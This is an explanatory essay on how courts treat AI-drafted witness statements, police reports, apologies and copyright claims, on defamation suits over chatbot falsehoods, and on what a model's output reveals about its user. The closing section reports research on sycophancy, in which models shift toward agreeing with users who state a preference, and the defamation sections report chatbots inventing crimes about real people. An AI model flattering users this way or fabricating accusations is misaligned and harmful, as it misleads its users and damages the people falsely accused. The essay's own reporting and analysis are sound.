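English civil courts require a witness statement to be in the witness's "own words" if practicable. This is partly a fiction, because solicitors usually prepare the statements. Practice Direction 57AC, which sets stricter rules for trials in the Business and Property Courts, lets a lawyer take the main responsibility for drafting but forbids content that goes beyond the notes of what the witness said. The Civil Justice Council quotes the White Book, the standard guide to civil procedure, which concludes that these rules generally seem to rule out drafting with generative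 AI.

The strongest reason to let a solicitor but not ChatGPT rephrase a witness's account is that a solicitor normally has notes to check the statement against, while a witness alone with a chatbot may have nothing. A solicitor also owes duties to the court and can explain where a sentence came from, whereas a model may fill a gap with something plausible. But the solicitor's client usually wants to win, which gives the solicitor a motive to improve the story that a model correcting grammar doesn't have.

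In the High Court case *William Quentin Godwin v Jason Peter Godwin* (2026), two brothers without lawyers disagreed about whether to bury their father in France or cremate him in England. Jason Godwin and his former wife, Lucie, disclosed in their witness statements that a "digital assistant", which turned out to be ChatGPT, had helped with grammar, spelling and presentation. Each claimed to have written and uploaded a first draft, then received a version with no words added, removed or rearranged. That is hard to reconcile with help on grammar, since correcting a sentence normally changes some of its words.

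Judge Klein didn't have the first drafts. He thought both witnesses sophisticated enough to have managed without ChatGPT, and pointed out that word processors already check spelling. He also found "digital assistant" an odd phrase. ChatGPT might have contributed it, or Jason might have been trying to obscure what he had used. Klein couldn't be sure the statements were in the witnesses' own words, and treated the evidence of both cautiously.

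His point about sophistication is weak, because plenty of capable writers use ChatGPT for emails they could write themselves. The point about the phrase is little more than speculation, as Klein more or less admitted by saying only that he couldn't rule out either possibility. The missing drafts matter much more, because they could have shown within minutes whether ChatGPT had changed anything. The law firm Reed Smith also stresses their absence in *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*. Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), from a Queensland lawyers' magazine, advises lawyers who tidy a statement with a chatbot to keep the first draft in case they need to show that nobody fabricated anything.

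Klein didn't exclude the statements, though, and he already had other reasons to be wary of Jason, who had made baseless claims to his frail father in a recorded phone call. Klein gave no weight to a statement made without AI by Natalie Jones, a friend of the father and a witness for the other side, chiefly because she didn't come to court and Jason couldn't cross-examine her. Jason and Lucie gave evidence in person, so they could be questioned about what they remembered.

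Klein also had to decide who had composed a letter that didn't involve AI. A month before he died, the father had signed a letter asking a French court to annul an earlier decision about his care. His son William first claimed that he had only been present when it was prepared, and later that he had typed it as his father dictated. Klein believed neither version and was sure that William had composed the whole letter. It made complex legal points, but recordings from the same period showed that the father was confused and couldn't keep track of a conversation. The letter also resembled William's own writing and repeated one of William's unfounded claims.

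The father's signature was genuine, but Klein gave the letter no weight because he wasn't satisfied that the father had understood it. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot's text if it wasn't clear that the signer had understood it. The depot manager would still be responsible for the unread incident report, because the manager could have read and understood it.

### A witness who rehearsed with a chatbot

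AI can also influence what a witness says without drafting a statement. The Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026) arose from a rape trial in which the complainant was the only prosecution witness. Partway through the trial, a download of the complainant's phone revealed two documents. They summarised what the complainant had recalled of the night, then listed 24 questions a defence lawyer was likely to ask, with suggested answers. The complainant said they had "put stuff into AI" to prepare for court.

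English law forbids coaching witnesses because even an honest witness may shift the emphasis of an account after learning what would sound better. In one case involving coaching, the defence argued that no cross-examination could separate the complainant's own evidence from somebody else's. The trial judge considered that the coaching had made a fair trial impossible and stopped the case.

In June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision and ordered a new trial. The complainant's main account came from a police interview apparently recorded years before the complainant used AI, so only the answers in cross-examination were in doubt. The judges added that human coaching usually happens behind closed doors, whereas everything the AI "coach" had provided was on record for the jury to see.

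The police interview is the more convincing reason because it gives jurors a version from before the coaching, which Klein lacked in Godwin. The record of the coaching was less complete than the judges' comparison implies, since they acknowledged that they didn't know what the complainant had typed. Without the prompts, one can't tell whether a suggested answer such as "I remember feeling dizzy before we left" was the complainant's own memory, reworded, or the model's invention.

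The Court of Appeal wanted witnesses to be "firmly discouraged" from preparing with AI, and warned that a court might have to exclude evidence in an extreme case. It also pointed out that complainants who use AI may face a more intrusive search of their phones.

### What witnesses may have to declare

The Supreme Court of New South Wales has stricter rules on AI for witness evidence than for lawyers' submissions. According to the Civil Justice Council, affidavits and witness statements there must state that AI wasn't used to generate their content. Lawyers may use AI for written submissions if they verify that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant.

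The Civil Justice Council's working group for England and Wales published its final report in late October 2026. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) and Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* describe its recommendations. The committee that writes the civil procedure rules would have to put them into effect. The working group kept its lenient approach to lawyers' documents but changed what it wanted from witnesses.

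| Document | Interim proposal, February 2026 | Final recommendation, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleadings and legal arguments | No declaration if a named lawyer takes responsibility | No declaration; lawyers stay responsible under their existing duties |
| Trial witness statements | The lawyer declares that AI wasn't used to generate the content, including by rephrasing it | The witness declares that AI hasn't "generated or influenced" the substantive content |
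| Expert reports | The expert explains any use beyond administrative tasks and names the tools | The expert declares any AI influence on the substance, in enough detail for others to test the evidence |

The final version is more lenient in one way. The interim proposal would have covered a witness who asked ChatGPT to rephrase a clumsy paragraph, but the new wording might not if the substance stayed the same. Carolino (2026) notes in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* that the declaration wouldn't ban any particular tool. Asking the witness about AI use is also sensible, because the witness may have used a chatbot before meeting a lawyer.

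But "influenced" may cover too much. Suppose the landlord's claim over the depot gate goes to trial, and the manager uses a chatbot to prepare a statement. One of the chatbot's questions, about whether anyone had reported problems with the van, reminds the manager that a driver complained about the brakes, and the manager adds a sentence about it. Every word of the statement is the manager's own, and the added sentence is true. But the manager couldn't honestly sign the declaration, because AI has influenced the substance of the statement, even though nobody would have objected to a solicitor asking the same question.

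Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports a similar worry among lawyers, who say that even routine preparation and research might count. Before the final report, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers had objected to requiring declarations at all. Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"* reports the association's fear that declarations would lead to extra disputes, adding cost and delay.

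Supporters of a declaration can reply that the danger is hard to detect without one. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reports a worry among respondents that AI might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" in ways that aren't immediately apparent. The working group accepted at the time that many of these concerns overlapped with existing rules on evidence. A declaration makes witnesses think about the problem and gives cross-examiners an obvious question to ask, but it does little about a witness who sincerely believes ChatGPT changed nothing important, as Jason and Lucie Godwin may have believed. Keeping the first draft would help more, because it doesn't depend on the witness's judgement of what counts as influence.

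Until there is clearer guidance, the law firm CMS notes, regulatory bodies have concluded that nobody should use AI to produce witness statements.

### Police reports

A police report serves as both a filing and a witness statement. The officer signs it in an official capacity and answers for its accuracy. It also records what the officer saw, and officers often reread their reports before testifying. If a model wrote the report, the officer may later rely on the model's wording as if it were their own memory.

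California's Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026, requires police agencies to make officers disclose when they used AI to write all or part of a report. The officer must also sign to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The agency has to keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the tool and which recordings the draft came from. In 2025, before the law required agencies to keep first drafts, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Axon had designed Draft One, which writes reports from body-camera audio, not to store the original draft.

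The law also provides that an AI draft isn't the officer's statement unless it becomes the official report. A defence lawyer can use the draft to see what the officer changed, but can't present it as the officer's earlier account, which is fair because the officer hadn't yet adopted it.

Comparing the AI draft with the officer's final report will reveal errors the officer corrected, but not invented details the officer overlooked, because those appear in both. Finding those requires comparing the report with the recording, which may not cover everything the officer saw.

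In November 2025, Judge Sara Ellis was hearing a case in Chicago about immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists. Body-camera footage showed an agent giving ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, and asking it to write the narrative for a report. In a footnote to her opinion, Ellis wrote that if agents were using ChatGPT for their use-of-force reports, this further undermined their credibility and might explain why the reports didn't match the footage.

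The two parts of that remark can support opposing arguments. If ChatGPT invented a detail, the agent who signed the report may not have lied about it, so an agent accused of perjury would want to prove that ChatGPT wrote the false sentence. But the report would then never have been good evidence of what the agent saw, even where it happens to be right, so an agent who needs the court to believe it would want to prove that ChatGPT didn't write the sentence. Ellis's remark was conditional, and she had the footage itself to show that reports were inaccurate.

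### Apologies

When an offender writes a letter of apology to a court, the judge reads it for signs of remorse. The wording matters in a way it doesn't in a legal argument, because a sincere letter is supposed to take the writer some thought. A chatbot can write a moving letter within seconds, so eloquence alone is almost no evidence of remorse. It was also weak evidence when a solicitor or relative helped with the letter, though that took some effort.

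An offender who uses a chatbot to write an apology may still be remorseful. Someone who writes poorly, or in a second language, may ask for help because they want to get the apology right. An offender who reads and sends the letter has adopted the apology, but that doesn't settle whether they feel sorry, which is what the judge wants to know.

The Dudley case suggests that a judge might test a written apology by hearing from the person who signed it or by checking how carefully the document was prepared. Both solicitors apologised in writing and produced certificates from a course on generative AI, dated four days before the hearing. Grimshaw accepted that Hussain was genuinely remorseful after hearing him in person. Qureshi, whom he had excused on medical grounds, apologised again in a further written statement, but it used an outdated form of the declaration that its contents were true.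 Grimshaw wrote that this "does raise an eyebrow" about whether she had really taken in the need for properly drafted documents, though he didn't hold it against her because she was ill.

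## Copyright and defamation rulings on who made the text

Judges seldom need to know who chose the words in a signed filing, but in copyright cases they do, because anyone claiming to be a text's author must show that they created it. In defamation cases, the main issue is who communicated a false statement to other people, and anyone can do that with words somebody else wrote. A user may therefore have no copyright in a chatbot's draft and still have to pay damages for publishing false statements in it.

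### Control over the expression

US copyright law protects expression, the particular words, shapes or sounds of a work, but not the ideas behind it. Someone with an idea for a novel about a haunted lighthouse has no copyright until they write some of it. In a 1989 case about a commissioned sculpture, the Supreme Court described the author as generally the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". People who use a generative model may supply only the idea, so their claim to authorship depends on how much their own decisions determined the expression.

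The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to count as its authors, at least with the technology then generally available. Writers who use AI as an aid keep their copyright, and their own expression stays protected where it is still perceptible in the output. But nobody has copyright in material that a model generated without enough human control over its expressive elements.

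The Office's earlier guidance used the example of a prompt for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user chooses the subject and style, but the model determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. Similarly, the manager who requested an incident report told the model about a collision, the driver's account and the absence of injuries, and the model wrote the sentences. The manager would have no copyright claim if another company copied the report's second paragraph.

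The U.S. Copyright Office also relies on how much the results vary. Its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", which produced twelve pitchers with different shapes, eyes and shades of green. Another prompt was for a happy white bunny with low ears, but several of the bunnies had high ones. Variation is good evidence that the user didn't control the details, but removing it wouldn't give the user control. A server that always returned the same text for a given prompt would still supply words that the user hadn't thought of. The Office accepts that randomness doesn't by itself rule out copyright.

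### Thaler and Allen

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture, listing his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as its author. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal. The court reasoned that much of the Copyright Act makes sense only for human authors, since copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and some rights pass to a widow or children. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026, without comment, which ended the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The appeals court's ruling established that a machine can't be the author, at least in that court's territory, but not how much a person has to do to become one.

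Jason Allen's case raises the second question. In 2022 Allen used Midjourney, an image generator, to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at a state art competition. He entered at least 624 prompts, chose an image and then altered it with other software. The Copyright Office was willing to register his alterations if he disclaimed the part Midjourney had generated. He refused and sued in September 2024.

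Allen compares his use of Midjourney to using a camera. The Supreme Court allowed copyright in photographs in an 1884 case about a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a machine had made the picture. The Office replies that the photographer had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light, and that Allen did nothing equivalent with his prompts. It compares him to a collector who gives a painter general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one.

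In the collector's case the painter owns the copyright, but if Allen loses, nobody will own the copyright in the Midjourney image. American courts have also refused copyright in a wildflower garden, because its form came from nature. Allen's persistence doesn't help him much either, since the Supreme Court held in 1991 that effort alone earns no copyright.

Allen also argues that he can copyright what Midjourney produced by adopting it. He draws on a 1951 case about engravings, in which a federal appeals court suggested that a copyist whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the accidental result and copyright it. The Copyright Office answers that the slip was at least the copyist's own work, whereas Allen approved something he hadn't made. This limit is sensible, because otherwise a person could become the author of a stranger's poem by approving of it. Someone who adopts a sentence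 can still be answerable for it, as earlier sections described, even if on the Office's view they aren't its author.

The Office's argument is weaker against someone who revises a text in conversation with a chatbot. The Office notes that nothing in the record shows that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th, so each attempt may have been independent of the others. It also says that his case doesn't concern newer models that let users edit an image step by step. Somebody who tells a chatbot to keep a paragraph, cut its second sentence and change "knew" to "suspected" has controlled some of the expression. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Has the Copyright Office become more receptive to AI-generated works?* (2025) predicts that the Office will register more partly AI-generated works as tools offer more options, because the Office so often limits its conclusions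 to current technology.

Allen's case still appears to be undecided. In January 2026 the Office asked the federal court in Colorado to uphold its refusal, and Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* lists no later step. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling by the end of September 2026.

### Owning the order but not the sentences

In 2024 the US Copyright Office registered *AI Machinations*, a novel that Elisa Shupe had written with extensive help from ChatGPT. The Office had first refused, but after an appeal it recognised Shupe's authorship of the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the AI-generated text. Copying the whole book would infringe that copyright, but copying a single generated sentence probably wouldn't.

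The registration treats the book like an anthology of old poems, whose editor holds copyright in the selection and order but not in the poems. The Office had done something similar in 2023 with *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic by Kristina Kashtanova with images from Midjourney. Kashtanova kept copyright in the text they had written and in the arrangement of text and images, but not in the images. The Office now says it has registered thousands of works created with AI.

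The answer to who composed a text can therefore differ between the whole work and its sentences. Shupe composed the book by deciding what went where, but did not compose many of its sentences. The distinction matters when someone uses a passage as evidence of what the writer thought. An author who keeps a generated paragraph and places it at the climax has shown that they thought it suited the story, but not that they came up with its wording.

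### Two Chinese rulings

Chinese courts have been more willing to credit users, though not in every case. In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court considered a blogger's use, without permission, of a picture of a young woman that Li had made with Stable Diffusion, another image generator. Li had chosen and ordered many prompts, including some for things to leave out, and had adjusted the settings until the picture looked right. The court found that these choices reflected Li's own aesthetic judgement, treated Li as the author and awarded 500 yuan, about $70.

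A court in Zhangjiagang, in eastern China, reached the opposite result over Midjourney pictures of children's chairs shaped like butterflies. The user, Feng, sued a company that had made similar chairs. Feng couldn't reproduce the pictures or provide original records of how they were made, and the court didn't think the prompts showed enough individual creative input.

Both courts looked for the user's own choices. The cases differed more in the users' evidence than in the legal test. In the US, Li's prompts would probably have counted as instructions, however many there were. The Zhangjiagang case shows why users who want credit should keep their prompts and drafts. Failing to reproduce a picture is weak evidence that its user made no creative choices, since generators rarely return the same picture twice. Missing records are a better reason to doubt that the user made such choices. Allen,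 too, declined to show the Copyright Office his prompts, because he feared it would be like explaining a magic trick.

### What a defamation claimant has to show

Defamation is a false statement that damages somebody's reputation. Its rules vary between American states, but three requirements matter most for co-written text.

- Publication means communicating the statement to at least one person other than the one it is about. A private email is enough.
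- Fault usually means at least negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. If the claimant is a public figure, the Constitution requires "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
- The reasonable reader is the imaginary person whose understanding counts. If such a reader wouldn't take the words as a factual claim about the claimant, there is no defamation.

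None of these requires the defendant to have composed the statement, or anyone to establish what a model believed or intended. The name "actual malice" is misleading, because the term concerns what the defendant knew, not whether the defendant wished anyone harm. When the defendant is a company, the claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind.

### Walters v. OpenAI

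The radio host Mark Walters brought one of the first defamation cases against OpenAI, in Georgia. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in an unrelated lawsuit. ChatGPT's summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim and never printed it.

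In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave several separate grounds, the last three of which the ABA Journal reported:

- A reasonable reader in the journalist's position couldn't have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the document, and he knew that it made mistakes.
- Walters hadn't shown negligence. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and OpenAI had warned users about them.
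- Walters was a public figure, and OpenAI hadn't acted with actual malice.
- He had suffered no actual damage, and he couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction or retraction.

The grounds were independent, so Walters would have lost even if Cason had been wrong about some of them. The first ground depends heavily on this particular reader, who had seen warnings during the same conversation and had the means to check. We can infer less from it about a trusting reader who sees a confident answer with a small notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. A newspaper couldn't escape liability by printing a notice like that on its front page every day.

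The finding on negligence also has a gap, because a company can be more careful than its competitors and still not careful enough if the whole industry is careless. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, welcomes Cason's refusal to make developers automatically liable for every hallucination. He also reads her as implying that steps against hallucination always rule out actual malice. That implication would go too far, because a company with excellent general safeguards could still ignore a letter telling it that a particular accusation was false.

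### Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

The activist Robby Starbuck complained before he sued Meta in April 2025. Its chatbot had said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The parties settled four months later, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The settlement did not establish who was liable for the chatbot's statement. *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reports that Meta also hired Starbuck as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot.

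His suit against Google, filed in Delaware in October 2025, has gone further. It lists 22 outputs from August to October of that year, which accused him of rape, stalking and shooting a man in the leg, among other things. Some mentioned an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Google doesn't claim that any of this is true. On July 24, 2026, Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the case, so it can proceed to discovery, when the parties have to exchange evidence.

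The ruling is narrow because Google had accepted, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, and because in Delaware a claim survives a motion to dismiss if the claimant could conceivably win, even if that is unlikely. Adams distinguished Walters's case because Cason had decided it on evidence, including evidence about what the reader had seen. Starbuck's complaint didn't include Google's warnings to users, so Adams left them for later. Adams also noted that Delaware doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement.

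Starbuck had warned Google about earlier false outputs in posts on X in 2023 and 2024, and had written to its legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. All 22 outputs came after those letters. This is the strongest part of his case on actual malice, because it could show that people at Google knew what the chatbot was producing. Much depends on the contents of the letters, which Adams hadn't seen. If they reported that the chatbot was wrongly placing him at the Capitol, Google knew about that falsehood when the chatbot repeated it on August 15. They would be weaker evidence about the shooting if nobody had mentioned a shooting before October, because Google would then have known only that its chatbot tended to produce false claims that Starbuck had committed crimes. A jury might still consider it reckless to do nothing about that.

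Two other allegations rest on what Google's chatbot said about itself. Starbuck alleges that it "admitted" giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck can't call the chatbot a habitual fabricator and then rely on what it said. Adams had no evidence either way, but thought it possible that the system tracked its users and understood its own design.

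That may be right for a motion to dismiss, but the "admissions" are close to worthless as evidence unless Google's records support them. A model can invent a specific detail, such as a seven-digit figure, when somebody asks for one. The answer about bias also depends on the question, and a chatbot asked why its maker wants to destroy someone may well give reasons. Calling the answers "admissions" suggests that Google made them. Even if a court treats the chatbot's accusations as Google's publications, that doesn't make its answers reliable evidence of what Google's executives wanted. For that, Starbuck will need emails, testimony or design documents from people at Google.

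### Wolf River Electric and two German orders

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. Its case is a better test of the grounds on which Walters lost. No government had ever sued the company, but according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers told it they had cancelled contracts after Google searches led them to believe it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices.

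If the complaint is accurate, readers believed the claim and acted on it, and the company can point to the contracts it lost. The company, a solar installer, probably isn't a public figure, so it would have to prove only negligence. The case still appears to be pending.

German courts have moved faster, partly because claimants there can get an order to stop a false statement without proving fault. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI over its chatbot Grok, which has its own account on the social network X. Grok had posted the false claim that Campact, a German campaign group, received public money. The court treated the post as a statement that xAI had made its own, because it appeared on Grok's account. This reasoning again relies on adoption, here by the developer, and it suits a chatbot that posts publicly in its own name better than one that drafts a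 letter for a user to sign.

On May 28, 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, that had wrongly linked two local publishers to scams. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation, a first* explains that the court treated the summaries as Google's own answers because they combined material from several sites into a structure that none of those sites had. One search returned similar claims even after the publishers had sent Google a legal warning. UTS (2026) mentions that Google's autocomplete had suggested adding "scam" to the companies' names, so a user who accepted the suggestion was hardly the source of the accusation.

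PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the order at €250,000 per violation. The Munich order, like the one in Hamburg, is preliminary, and Google told Reuters it planned to appeal, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*.

### Whether Section 230 protects the developer

American websites are rarely liable for what their users post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, forbids courts to treat a "provider or user" of an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The protection doesn't cover information that the service helped to create, because the Act counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as one of its providers.

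For this reason, Volokh and Bambauer conclude in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. Their conclusion seems right for invented accusations. If Starbuck's complaint is correct, nobody had posted online that he shot a man in the leg. The users who asked about him didn't supply the accusation either, so Google would have no other author to point to. In its motion, Google didn't rely on Section 230 and challenged only the pleading of publication, actual malice and damages.

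Developers have a better argument in two situations. If a chatbot quotes a defamatory sentence word for word from a website, the website's author provided that information, much as with a search result. If a user types that a neighbour is a thief and asks for a more elegant version, the accusation came from the user, and the developer could argue that its model changed only the style. A court might still find that the model had helped to develop the accusation if it added a date, a victim and a stolen bicycle. As with hearsay, judges may have to compare the output with its source sentence by sentence.

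### Users who elicit or repeat a falsehood

A user who gets a chatbot to produce a falsehood and shows it to nobody hasn't published it. If the falsehood is about that user, the developer hasn't published it either, because nobody else has seen it. People also generally can't sue over a defamatory statement they deliberately provoked. Google made a related argument in November 2025, claiming that Starbuck had misused its tools to make them "hallucinate" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). Even if that is true, it wouldn't defeat a claim over what other people saw when they asked ordinary questions.

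A user who passes the falsehood on becomes a publisher. Under the traditional rule, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is as liable as the person who first made it, even if they add "according to ChatGPT". The label can still matter, because a reasonable reader may take "ChatGPT told me this and I doubt it" as a joke about chatbots. The journalist in Walters's case avoided the problem by checking the story and dropping it.

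Suppose the third paragraph of the incident report had falsely said "the garage skipped the brake inspection". If the manager leaves the draft in the transcript, the manager has published nothing, although the chatbot's developer may have published the sentence to the manager. If the manager sends the report to head office, the manager has published a damaging claim about the garage. Whether the manager read it first makes little difference to publication. Couriers aren't usually liable for sealed letters whose contents they had no reason to suspect, but the manager sent the report as their own.

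Whether the manager read the report matters more to fault. A manager who noticed the claim about the garage, and knew that the prompt hadn't mentioned any inspection, had an obvious reason to check. One who didn't read the report was careless in a different way, and may not have known that it accused anybody. Many states also protect reports that employees make in good faith to people who need the information, so the manager might win even after sending a false statement. That protection is weaker for someone who recklessly disregarded whether the report was true.

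Section 230 protects users as well as providers, so it may help some people who repost a chatbot's false accusations. In 2006 California's highest court applied it to a woman who had posted an article that somebody else wrote. If the developer counts as the provider of a chatbot's false accusation, a user who posts that accusation online could likewise claim to be sharing another's information. The argument would be strongest for somebody who reposts a public answer from Grok. It would be much weaker for somebody who presented the answer as their own work, or who wrote a leading prompt and so might be partly responsible for creating the accusation.

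### Owning a text and answering for it

The manager can be liable for what the model wrote even though the model did too much for the manager to be the author. Newspapers were in this position long before chatbots. When a newspaper prints a reader's defamatory letter, the reader normally owns the copyright in the letter, and the garage it defames can sue the newspaper.

The purposes of the two bodies of law justify the difference. Copyright restricts what others may do with a text, often for more than a century, to encourage people to create. infoDOCKET's *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) quotes Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office, as arguing that protecting expression determined by a machine would undermine that goal. Some commenters on the Office's plans disagreed because they thought protection would lead to more works. Even if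 Congress accepted their argument and gave users copyright in everything they generate, the garage would have the same defamation claim against the manager.

Defamation law protects people's reputations, and the garage loses the same customers whether the manager, a ghostwriter or a model made up the missed inspection. If only composers were liable, people could have a model write their accusations and then spread them without legal risk. Similarly, people get credit for composing a text and blame for releasing it, which explains most of the credit–blame asymmetry that Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues described.

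Developers' terms of use can cause a similar confusion. OpenAI's terms, for example, give users whatever rights OpenAI has in the output. This settles who may use the text between OpenAI and the user, but the garage never agreed to those terms, so they can't remove its claim against either party. A developer also can't defend itself by arguing that its model can't be an author. Courts have held companies to what their customer-service chatbots told people, and did not ask who owned the text.

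A user can lack copyright in a text and still be liable for it, but they can't easily give one account of how it was made to claim copyright and another to avoid liability. Someone who registers a book like Shupe's claims to have selected and arranged its contents, so if a passage defames a neighbour, they will struggle to say they never read it. A manager who defends a libel claim by proving that a report went out unread can't also claim to have shaped any particular paragraph of it.

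## Experiments on models: what an output reveals about its user

The landlord's lawyers want the sentence "we knew the brakes were worn" because it might reveal what the manager knew. A transcript can show that a model composed the sentence, but that doesn't settle whether it is evidence about the manager. Probability theory limits how much an output can reveal about its user. Experiments on models show that other things also shape an output, such as flattery, habit and chance.

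### The limit set by the prompt

Let B be what the user believes, such as whether the manager knew about the brakes. Let P be the prompt, counting everything that reaches the model: the typed request, uploaded files, earlier turns and any stored memory of the user. Let O be the output. The mutual information I(B;O) is the average amount by which learning O reduces one's uncertainty about B, usually measured in bits, and I(B;P) is the same quantity for learning P. If B affects O only through P, then

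I(B;O) ≤ I(B;P)

so an output reveals no more about the user than the prompt does. This is the data-processing inequality. To prove it, one adds up what P and O together reveal about B in two different orders:

I(B;P) + I(B;O|P) = I(B;O) + I(B;P|O)

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Someone who already knows the prompt learns nothing more about the belief from the output, because everything else in the output comes from the model and chance. The second term on the left is therefore zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(B;P) is at least as large as I(B;O).

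The condition is reasonable for a depot manager, since nothing in the model's training depended on what the manager saw in the yard. It can fail for a well-known politician, whose opinions the model may have learned in training. If an AI agent looks up the van's service log while drafting, the log has to count as part of P.

The inequality limits the information in a text, but a reader may still notice something in an output that they missed in a long conversation, because the output can state what was only implicit there. A court that has the whole prompt should still look for the manager's beliefs in the prompt first, and then look at what the manager did with the draft.

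### The worn brakes in numbers

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. Here it is the probability of seeing the evidence if the manager knew about the brakes, divided by the probability of seeing it if the manager didn't. Suppose that the manager would type the same short prompt either way, and that 30 of 100 reruns of that prompt produce the damning sentence. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

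| Evidence | Probability if the manager knew | Probability if the manager didn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence appears in the draft | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| The manager reads the sentence and keeps it | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| The manager sends the draft unread | about the same | about the same | near 1 |

A ratio of 1 means that the sentence's appearance is no evidence either way. It would be 1 whether the sentence appeared in 99 reruns or only one, because the sentence would appear equally often for both kinds of manager.

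Keeping the sentence is different, because that is the manager's own choice. If head office had thought there was a 20% chance that the manager knew, the odds were 1 to 4. Multiplying by 6 makes them 6 to 4, or a 60% chance. Similarly, in the Krafton case, the chief executive's use of ChatGPT's strategy was better evidence of his aims than the strategy's wording.

The ratio of 6 depends on a guess about how managers behave, which could be badly wrong because managers who knew about the brakes have the most to lose from a written admission. If only 5% of them would leave the sentence in, the ratio falls to 0.05/0.1, or 0.5, and keeping the sentence becomes mild evidence that the manager didn't know. One would have to watch real managers edit reports to find out which ratio is closer to the truth.

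A manager who sends the draft unread hasn't reacted to the sentence, so the ratio stays near 1. It may not be exactly 1, because somebody with a guilty conscience might be more likely to read the report first.

### When the prompt is lost

If nobody saved the prompt, the output is only indirect evidence of what it said. Suppose that one in five managers who knew the brakes were worn would have mentioned it in the prompt, that managers who didn't know never would have, and that mentioning it raised the chance of getting the sentence from 0.3 to 0.9. A manager who knew then had a 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 chance of getting the sentence, against 0.3 for one who didn't. The sentence is 1.4 times as likely if the manager knew, which is weak evidence of knowledge. A surviving prompt that mentioned worn brakes would have shown that the manager knew.

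Software can try to reconstruct a lost prompt. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a model to predict each token from the ones that follow it, so that it can propose a prompt from a single response. In a test on 100 prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations, it recovered 65% exactly when a small Qwen model had written the responses, and 17% when a Llama model had. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, raised exact recovery from 17% to 60% in one of their tests, but their method requires the model's probabilities for each next token, which a printed report doesn't include.

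These methods look for a prompt that would produce a text like the given one. They are risky as evidence because, as Suhail and colleagues stress, many different prompts can produce similar responses. A reconstruction of the manager's prompt might well mention worn brakes just because the output does, and a detail the model made up would then look like something the manager had typed.

### Models that agree with their users

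Users often show in their prompts what they want to hear, and models tend to say it, which researchers call sycophancy. This comes partly from training models on people's choices between pairs of answers. According to *PARROT* (2025), Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 such comparisons and estimated that matching the user's beliefs made an answer about 6% more likely to be chosen.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 decisions with no right answer, such as what to call a cat or which job to take. The models could reply only yes or no, and they were asked about both options in each decision so that their own preferences cancelled out. When the user asked neutrally whether Luna was the better name, the models agreed 48% of the time on average. When the user first wrote "I've settled on Luna", agreement rose by 24 percentage points, and it rose in 105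 of the 106 models.

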